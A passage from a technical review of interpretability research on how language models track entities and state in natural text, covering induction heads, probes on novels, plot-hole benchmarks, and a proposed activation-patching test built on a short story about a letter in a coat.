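| "The guard that the doctor liked" | 76 | 80 |
| "The guard" | 67 | 78 |
| Wikipedia | 73 | 82 |

The circuit was almost as important on Wikipedia sentences as on the template it came from, which is good evidence that the model uses the same components on human-written text. But most of the Wikipedia examples are fragments such as "The walls of the nave", which are structured almost like the template. The circuit failed when the researchers added an adverb to the end of the template, as in "The guard near the doctors often". For this circuit, the type of word just before the verb seems to matter more than whether a person or a program wrote the sentence.

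### Induction heads tested on web pages

Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, made a similar comparison for induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence. If a text contains A followed by B, and later A again, an induction head attends to the earlier B and helps the model predict B next. Xu looked for such heads with 2,000 sequences in which A and B were random tokens. The chosen heads gave B at least 50 times as much attention as it would have received if they had spread their attention evenly.

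In OLMoE, which has seven billion parameters and uses about one billion at a time, four of the 256 heads met this threshold. Removing them reduced accuracy on the random sequences from 4.8% to zero, while removing random heads from the same layers reduced it to 1.3%.

Xu then used OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and selected positions where the next token had appeared earlier in the text. At these positions, removing the four induction heads affected accuracy 7.5 times as much as removing random heads from the same layers, and affected the correct token's score 13.5 times as much. In Pythia 410M, removing heads found on random sequences also worsened predictions on natural text, though Xu gives no figure.

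These heads therefore matter on natural text, but the ratios do not show how much of the model's copying depends on them. The selected positions also include cases that do not need induction, since a common word such as "the" has usually appeared before. The experiment supports the conclusion that the heads found on random tokens contribute to induction on real text, but not Xu's stronger conclusion that they are the circuit for it.

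Induction is also a much simpler ability than binding, and continuing a repeated phrase is not enough to answer the static box prompts.

### What overlap can establish

Two circuits can use different heads and still perform the same function. In a study of subject-verb agreement in Pythia 1B, Yao and colleagues found that two heads in layer 15 carried most of the information about the subject's number early in training. About an eighth of the way through, a head in layer 13 became the most important, although the model had been good at agreement since the first 2% of training. Of the 21 neurons that formed the core of the circuit at the subject at that point, 18 were still in the core at the end. Information from these neurons had largely switched to passing through the new head. If training can move a function to another head without much change in behaviour, a model could also use different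 heads for the same function in a list and in a story. Tang and colleagues found such a case within box prompts, where the early heads for listed and added objects barely overlapped but worked when transplanted.

Low overlap can also come from the search method. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) applied two standard methods to the same models and tasks, and the circuits that the two methods found for the same task had an average overlap of only 0.23. Random variation in the prompts can lower overlap too. Rai and colleagues found an overlap of 0.58 between circuits from two halves of the same dataset, so the overlap of 0.45 to 0.48 in their three failing pairs is only 0.10 to 0.13 below that baseline. Two random sets of edges would have an overlap of about 0.03.

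High overlap is not conclusive either. With one of their methods, Li and Subramani found an average overlap of 0.56 between circuits for different tasks, including addition and school science questions. Removing another task's circuit reduced accuracy almost as much as removing the task's own, and the average difference was 0.7 percentage points. The shared components were mostly the parts of a layer that process one position at a time, and the few shared attention heads had general-purpose roles. A model could use these components for both a box list and a story even if it tracked entities differently in each.

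The unit of comparison also affects the result. Li and Subramani found that circuits built from individual neurons were much more specific to each task but varied greatly from one example to the next. Overlap figures for edges, heads and neurons therefore can't be compared directly.

A circuit that works on two kinds of text can also contain a separate mechanism for each. Rai and colleagues searched for a single circuit in Llama using a mix of addition problems and box prompts, and the circuit they found scored 92% on addition and 70% on boxes. But the circuit found on boxes alone scored 12% on addition, and the one found on addition alone scored −17% on boxes. Of the combined circuit's edges, 55% were shared only with the box circuit and 15% only with the addition circuit. A search that pooled box lists and stories could likewise find a circuit that worked on both, even if the model handled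 them separately.

For a better comparison, researchers would find one circuit on lists and another on stories, then test each on the other kind of text. The lists and stories would need the same number of entities, with questions about the same positions, because those differences alone changed the circuits for box prompts. A circuit for an unrelated task would provide a baseline. To show that shared heads serve the same function, researchers would also have to change the information those heads carry, such as an ordering ID, and check that the answer changes in the same way in both texts.

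### Why entity state is harder to test in ordinary text

Induction and agreement are convenient to study in ordinary text because the text contains the right answer. For induction, a program can find repeated tokens and check whether the model predicts the next token. For agreement, the answer is the verb in the original sentence, and there are only two forms to compare. Yao and colleagues had to write the counterfactual Wikipedia sentences by hand, but they only had to change the subject and its verb in each one.

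The location of an object rarely appears as the next word. In the story about Ruth's letter, the text after Colin runs into the rain could go on for pages without mentioning where the letter is. To test a model on the letter's location, someone has to read the story, write a question and work out the answer. A counterfactual version would also need changes to later sentences. Rai and colleagues used 600 prompts for each circuit, and every prompt had to have the same number of tokens as its counterfactual. Producing that many matched pairs from published stories would take a lot of careful editing.

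A program could instead search for sentences that name an object's location, such as "Colin took the letter out of the coat", and have the model predict the last word. But a model might predict "coat" because letters are often in coats, or because "coat" followed "letter" earlier in the story. The easiest cases to collect automatically would therefore often not require tracking the object.

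## Evidence from fiction and other human-written narratives

*Locations of Characters in Narratives* (Özyurt, Arkhmammadova and Yuret, 2025) measures how accurately models locate the characters in fifteen of Hans Christian Andersen's tales and in Jane Austen's novel *Persuasion*. Other researchers have trained probes on fiction, and one group removed parts of models and tested the altered models on stories and blog posts. These experiments use much richer text than a list of boxes, but they reveal less about how a model binds one thing to another.

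### Where the characters are in Andersen and Austen

One researcher recorded 249 locations in the tales and another recorded 264 in the novel. For each location, they marked the point in the text where a reader can be sure the character is there, and they listed the acceptable answers. At one point in "The Real Princess", for example, eight phrases count as correct for the prince, including "the castle" and "home". The researchers gave each of five models as much of the text leading up to the marked point as it could take, and asked where the character was.

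The baseline for comparison with the models is a simple rule that finds the latest mention of the character and picks the nearest place name. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| | Andersen | *Persuasion* |
|---|---|---|
| Best model | 61.9 (LLaMA 2 13B Chat) | 56.1 (Flan-T5-XXL) |
| Nearest place name | 55.8 | 46.3 |

The models score slightly higher than the rule, although the rule had some advantages. It used place names from the researchers' annotations, and its score excludes 34 questions because the character's name did not appear in the text in the expected form.

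Two choices in the evaluation also raised the models' scores. Özyurt and colleagues tried 23 wordings of the prompt and reported each model's result with its best one. Across all 23, LLaMA 2 averaged only 24.9% on the tales. The scoring also accepted answers that partly matched a phrase on the list. When the researchers required an exact match, LLaMA 2's best score fell from 61.9% to 24.5%, probably in large part because chat models tend to answer in whole sentences.

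Each passage stops as soon as the text has established the location, so a model seldom has to track a location through later events. Some questions are still hard because the text only implies the location. In "The Swineherd", a prince works in a dirty little room by the pigsty, and a princess "happened to walk that way", so the right answer for the princess is "by the pigsty".

Adding the sentence "John went into the kitchen" to the end of each passage from the tales lowered the accuracy of one model, T0++, from 57.0% to 52.2%, a difference of about 12 questions. A model that tracked each character's location would not have been affected by this sentence. All five models date from 2023 or earlier, and current models would probably do much better, so these scores are more useful for showing what the questions require than for judging what models can do now.

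### A probe on *Pride and Prejudice*

Bei, Chun and colleagues (2026), in *Do BERT Embeddings Encode Narrative Dimensions?*, used the first five chapters of another Austen novel. ChatGPT labelled 5,088 words and short phrases from these chapters as time, space, causality, character or none of these, and the researchers checked every label. They then trained a probe to predict the labels from the last layer of BERT, an older model that uses the context on both sides of each word.

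The probe was right 94% of the time, while a probe trained on random vectors was right 47% of the time. But 70% of the labels were "none of these", so always giving that answer would have scored 70%. The probe's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.97 for the character category, 0.77 for time, 0.60 for causality and 0.59 for space. The causality score is based on only eight test examples.

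Random vectors are also a weak baseline because they do not identify the word. About 60% of the character labels belong to pronouns and another 19% to proper nouns, so a probe could do well by recognising parts of speech. Bei and colleagues acknowledge that they still need to compare their probe with one given only part-of-speech information.

Even a perfect score would not be evidence of binding, because the labels do not connect one word to another. The probe can classify "Mr. Bingley" as a character and "Netherfield" as a place without any information that Bingley rented Netherfield. Testing for binding would require labels for who lives where, and a comparison between passages in which the same house has different residents.

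*Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026) measures how much BERT's predictions on unseen novels improve when its training data includes fiction. In the sample of passages where predictions improved most, every passage had several characters talking, thinking or touching one another. This suggests that BERT learns about relations between characters from novels, although most passages in novels probably have several characters anyway. The study does not test whether BERT tracks which character has which object.

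### A vegetarian who orders a cheeseburger

Contradictions test more directly whether a model remembers facts about a character. *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (de Langis, Öncel and colleagues, 2026) used 25 pairs of short stories. Psychologists wrote 18 of the pairs for experiments on human readers, and the research team drafted the other seven with Claude.

In one version of a story, Mary has been a strict vegetarian for ten years, and in the other she has never worried about her diet. Both later contain the sentence "Mary ordered a cheeseburger and fries", which contradicts only the first. The researchers trained probes on the activations at the end of that sentence and at the end of the story to tell the two versions apart. They also asked the models whether the stories were coherent. The table shows how often each method separated coherent stories from incoherent ones. Guessing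 would score 50%.

| Model | Probe at the critical sentence | Probe at the end of the story | Model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85.0 | 66.7 | 59.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94.2 | 81.7 | 76.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 80.0 | 68.3 | 72.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.8 | 81.7 | 70.7 |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 85.0 | 60.0 | 51.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 84.2 | 62.5 | 73.7 |

Writing out their reasoning before answering did not give the last two models a clear advantage. The gap between probes and answers also appeared in ratings on a seven-point scale. Llama 3.1 70B rated the coherent stories 6.47 on average and the incoherent ones 4.61, but Qwen 2.5 7B rated them 6.63 and 6.61. In an earlier version of the study from 2025, de Langis and colleagues report almost the same ratings for the 18 pairs written by psychologists alone, so the stories drafted with Claude do not explain the result.

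The comparison favours the probes, because the researchers trained them on labelled examples and applied them to the critical sentence, whereas the models had to find the contradiction themselves. As de Langis and colleagues point out, the information may remain at that sentence, where attention can still reach it, so the weaker results at the end of the story do not mean that it was lost.

A third version of the stories is more relevant to binding. In it, Mary's friend Joan overhears people talking about a strict vegetarian and wrongly assumes they mean Mary. The text still mentions both a vegetarian and a cheeseburger, but Mary is not the vegetarian, so she can order the cheeseburger without contradiction. A model that binds the trait to the right person should represent this story differently from the one in which Mary is a vegetarian.

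Probes told those two versions apart with only 41% to 64% accuracy, compared with 80% to 92% for the original pairs in the same analysis. The high scores on the original pairs may therefore come from a clash between the words "vegetarian" and "cheeseburger", regardless of who the vegetarian is.

De Langis and colleagues suggest that the activations reflect surprise more than incoherence. But that doesn't explain why the probes also failed to separate the story about Joan's mistake from the plain coherent one (43% to 54%), in which the cheeseburger is no surprise. With so few stories, the probes may have had too little training data.

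The probes were also more accurate when an event conflicted with its setting, such as a rainstorm in the desert, than when someone acted out of character. Readers need only general knowledge to find rain in the desert odd, but they have to remember from the story that Mary is a vegetarian to notice that she has acted out of character. Human readers spent about the same time on the critical sentence in both kinds of story (1,968 and 1,914 milliseconds). This is weak evidence that models depend more on general knowledge than people do, because there were only 10 stories of one kind and 15 of the other.

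### Plot holes in edited fairy tales

Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025), in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, looked for contradictions in stories that people had written for readers. They collected fairy tales, myths and other short stories from Project Gutenberg, an online library of old books, and used OpenAI's GPT-4 models to introduce plot holes:

1. A model divides a story into three acts and lists facts from the first act.
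2. It rewrites the whole story so that one of these facts is false, changing whatever else has to change.
3. The researchers join the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts. The later acts now contradict the first.
4. A model checks that there is a contradiction, and at least three people then check it again.

The main test has 207 edited stories and 207 unedited ones. A second set has 200 fairy tales, which are almost four times as long on average. The table gives the percentage of stories each model correctly classified as having a plot hole or not.

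| | Average of 731 words | Average of 2,703 words |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50 | 50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57 | 53 |
| GPT-4o, with written reasoning | 64 | 56 |
| o1, medium effort | 70 | 61 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76 | 56 |
| Nine English students, on 50 stories | 76 | Not tested |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched the students on the shorter stories, but no model did well on the longer ones. These models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores don't indicate how well current models would do.

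Some of the models' mistakes involved state. They miscounted the surviving characters or misjudged how much time had passed, and reported plot holes that were not there. The students' errors mostly came from overlooking a detail. Models also misread motives, for instance by treating a character's bluff as a contradiction, so a low score on this test does not always mean that a model failed to track the state of the story.

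Ahuja and colleagues found similar errors when models summarised fairy tales. In one tale, a dragon falls into a year-long sleep, his brothers wake him and he chases a prince. Claude 3.5 Haiku's summary left out the brothers, so the dragon should still be asleep when he chases the prince. To count such errors, the researchers used their best plot-hole detector, which flagged 31% of the original tales and at least 45% of each model's summaries. The detector evidently flags some stories wrongly, but the difference suggests that summaries lose facts that later events depend on.

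### Removing the components that respond to narrative

Unlike these studies, Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) changed a model's activations in *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*, and they tested the effects partly on text that people had written. They measured narrativity, the degree to which a text is like a story, on a scale from 1 to 5 by averaging ratings for the prominence of characters, the ordering of events and the vividness of the world.

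Liu and colleagues used 13,530 short passages from 18 genres to look for components that were more active on more narrative texts. They examined attention heads, neurons and the features of sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that splits the residual stream into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They kept every component whose activity correlated with narrativity at 0.5 or higher.

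They then removed each group of components and measured how much worse the model became at predicting the next token in 394 other passages. If the components matter especially for stories, the damage should be greater in passages with higher narrativity. The table shows how many components they removed and, in brackets, the correlation between damage and narrativity.

| Model | Heads | Neurons | Features |
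|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 2 (−0.01) | 2,534 (0.84) | 695 (0.83) |
| Gemma 2 2B | 3 (0.13) | 3,470 (0.65) | 2,529 (0.86) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28 (0.27) | 4,157 (0.65) | 1,211 (0.84) |

For random groups of the same size, the correlation was between −0.06 and 0.07. The neurons and features therefore matter more for stories than for other text, but the evidence for the heads is weak.

Removing the features also changed what the models wrote. When the researchers asked for stories, the rating for characters fell by 1.86 points in Gemma and 1.53 in Llama, compared with 0.36 and 0.06 when they removed random features. Asked for a story about repairing a bicycle, Llama had originally written a first-person account of swerving to avoid a car. Without the features most closely related to characters, it wrote that repairing a bicycle "is a task that requires patience" and began to list the steps.

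The effects on comprehension were smaller. On a test of choosing the right ending for a four-sentence English story, removing the features lowered Gemma's accuracy by 9.1 percentage points more than removing random ones did, and Llama's by 6.4 points more. On questions about personal blog posts, the extra losses were 2.8 and 1.6 points. On science questions, which served as a control, removing the features lowered accuracy no more than removing random ones did.

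The blog result is an intervention on human-written narrative, but it does not concern who holds what. Suppose the story about Ruth's letter has two versions, one with the letter in the coat and one with it in a drawer. Both are equally narrative, so a component whose activity depended only on narrativity would be equally active in both, and its activity could not indicate where the letter is.

Removing that component might still make the model worse at finding the letter, because other components may work properly only when the model is treating the text as a story. A fall in accuracy would therefore not show where the binding is. An intervention can show this only if it changes one specific answer into another, such as "letter" into "key".

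Some of the features that Liu and colleagues removed may well carry bindings, but the experiment cannot identify them because it removes hundreds or thousands at a time. Others seem to have little to do with characters or events. For example, one of the Gemma features most strongly correlated with narrativity was automatically described as "punctuation and sentence endings".

Six searches of the preprint server arXiv in December 2026, covering papers from mid-2024 onwards, found no published intervention on binding or state in human-written narrative. The searches covered only arXiv, so such an experiment may exist elsewhere. Recent work on binding still uses much simpler text. In November 2026, for example, Li and Webb swapped binding IDs in lists of two pairs.

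### A causal test on the story about Ruth's letter

In the story about Ruth's letter, she slips the letter into her brother's coat and later hands the coat to Colin, who puts it on and leaves. The story is short enough to show what a test on published fiction would involve, but it is only an illustration, so a result on it would not be evidence about such fiction.

The obvious way to make a counterfactual pair is to change "coat" to "desk", but then Colin would put on a desk.

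One solution, used by Ahuja and colleagues, is to have a language model rewrite everything that depends on the changed fact. This takes a lot of work, since human readers rejected about 30% of the resulting plot holes even after automatic filtering. The rewritten text also differs from the original in many places, so there is often no matching token to copy an activation from.

For an interchange intervention, it is better to add a second object and swap the two. This is text A:

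> Ruth slipped the letter into her brother's grey coat and the key into the drawer. When the cab came she handed the old thing to Colin, who put it on and ran out into the rain. Colin was now carrying the

Text B is the same as Text A except that "letter" and "key" are swapped. The second sentence can stay the same, but the answer changes from "letter" in A to "key" in B. To answer correctly, a model has to connect Colin to the coat and the coat to the object in it.

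This solution works only for facts that the rest of the story does not depend on. In "The Real Princess", the queen hides peas under a pile of mattresses to find out whether her guest is a princess. If the queen put the peas in a drawer instead, the guest would sleep well and the tale would lose its ending. Researchers could insert a sentence about two unimportant objects into Andersen's text, but they would then be testing a binding from their own sentence, with Andersen's prose as context.

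A model could pass information from B to A in several forms, and this pair cannot distinguish them all. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) makes the general point that the counterfactual prompt essentially defines the task an experiment tests. In both A and B, the object in the coat comes first. If the vector at the last word contained only "first object", copying it from B to A would change nothing, even if the model relied on it. A third text, C, avoids this by using new objects in the opposite order:

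> Ruth slipped the ticket into the drawer and the ring into her brother's grey coat.

The rest of C is the same as A. Researchers could copy the vector at the final "the" from C into A, then repeat this with a version of C that ends "Still in the drawer was the". The table shows what the model should answer in A, depending on what the copied vector contains.

| Content of the copied vector | C ends with Colin | C ends with the drawer |
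|---|---|---|
| The name of the answer | ring | ticket |
| Its place in the order of objects | key | letter |
| The container it is in | letter | key |
| Nothing relevant | letter | letter |

Each row has a different pair of answers, so the two experiments together would identify which kind of information the model uses, at least if it uses only one. Researchers have established such differences for lists and very simple stories, but apparently not for text that mentions a coat and later calls it "the old thing".

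### Several mentions of one coat

The vector at the last word can show what the model retrieves, but not where the model stored the binding. To find out, researchers would copy the vectors for the coat from C into A. If they replaced the vectors at only the first of the coat's three mentions, a tag left on "it" could keep the answer the same, and they might wrongly conclude that the model does not store a tag with the coat.

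The best available remedy is to find every mention and change them all at once. Coreference resolution programs can group the mentions. *Bridging Context Gaps* (2024) uses one to replace vague mentions with more specific phrases, so that long texts are easier for models to follow. Replacing "the old thing" with "the coat" would simplify this experiment too, but it would remove one of the differences between a story and a list, so it is better to use the groups only to decide which activations to copy. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) already treats all the tokens of an entity's name as one location for this purpose.

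Coreference programs make mistakes, and they could wrongly link a phrase like "the old thing" to the letter. Changing all the mentions together also shows only that at least one of them matters. Finding out which ones matter means testing seven combinations for three mentions, and a character in a novel may have hundreds.

Researchers who replace more activations may also change more that they didn't intend to. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, says that patching can change correlated variables together and create internal states that never occur in normal use, and lists these among its main risks. A narrower patch reduces these risks. In their simulated file system, Mouseli and Moayedi replaced only the part of the last token's vector along the average difference between counterfactual pairs. This had about the same effect as replacing the whole vector,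 while replacing the part along a random direction had no effect. However, the method needs many pairs to estimate the average, and it would miss a binding that the model represents differently in each story.

### Answers that are plausible, long or disputed

Swapping the objects also guards against guessing from plausibility, since a fixed preference for "letter" gives the right answer in A and the wrong one in B. Researchers can also delete the first sentence and check which object the model prefers without it. They can keep only the pairs that a model gets right in both versions, but this selects the stories it already handles well, so researchers would learn little about how it fails.

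Drożdż and Heilbron controlled for plausibility in their generated stories by using invented words and absurd objects. In a text by Andersen or Austen, these would spoil the prose that the experiment is meant to test. Invented words also cause problems when a model splits them into several tokens. A model may also have memorised famous stories. Swapping two details makes the text contradict the memorised version, which helps detect recall but may also make the model behave unusually.

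Long answers are a problem because most methods look at a single token. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) reports that almost all research of this kind uses tasks with one-token answers. "Letter" and "key" fit this limit, but a more natural question would be where the letter is, and the answers would be "her brother's grey coat" in A and "the drawer" in B.

*Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), a study of how models read numbers from bar charts, has a method that would work here. It scores a whole answer *a* by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens, supplying the earlier tokens of the answer each time:

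*S*(*a*) = Σₜ log *P*(*a*ₜ | text, question, *a*₁ … *a*ₜ₋₁)

Let *M* be the score of "her brother's grey coat" minus the score of "the drawer". The researchers would calculate it for text A, for text B, and for text B with some activations copied from A. The effect of the intervention is then

*R* = (*M*_patched − *M*_B) / (*M*_A − *M*_B)

For example, if *M* is 4 in text A, −3 in text B and 2.6 after patching, then *R* = 5.6/7 = 0.8, meaning the copied activations restored 80% of the difference. The longer answer tends to score lower because it has more tokens, but this affects all three values of *M* similarly, so it largely cancels out in *R*.

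With this method, a few early tokens may determine most of the score, because "coat" is easy to predict once the model has "her brother's grey". The method also ignores other correct answers, such as "Colin's pocket". Researchers could add up the probabilities of all the phrases on a list like the one for Andersen's prince, but they would have to write a list for every question, and no list would be complete.

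Finally, readers may disagree about the answer. Colin is wearing the coat, but it is still her brother's, and readers could disagree about whether Ruth "has" the letter once it is in the cab. When a second group of people annotated the Andersen tales, 165 of their 313 annotations (52.7%) agreed with the originals. Some of the disagreements may have been about whether the text gave a location at all.

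A precise question avoids part of the problem. For example, "Colin was now carrying the" has a clearer answer than "The letter belongs to". The best further remedy is to have several people read each story and to keep only the questions they answer the same way. This takes a lot of time. Ahuja and colleagues paid readers to check only a third of their longer fairy tales, and the lead author checked the rest. Filtering by agreement also removes questions whose answers depend on interpretation, such as whether Colin suspects something is in the pocket. The remaining questions would mostly be about plainly stated facts, the kind most like those in the box task.
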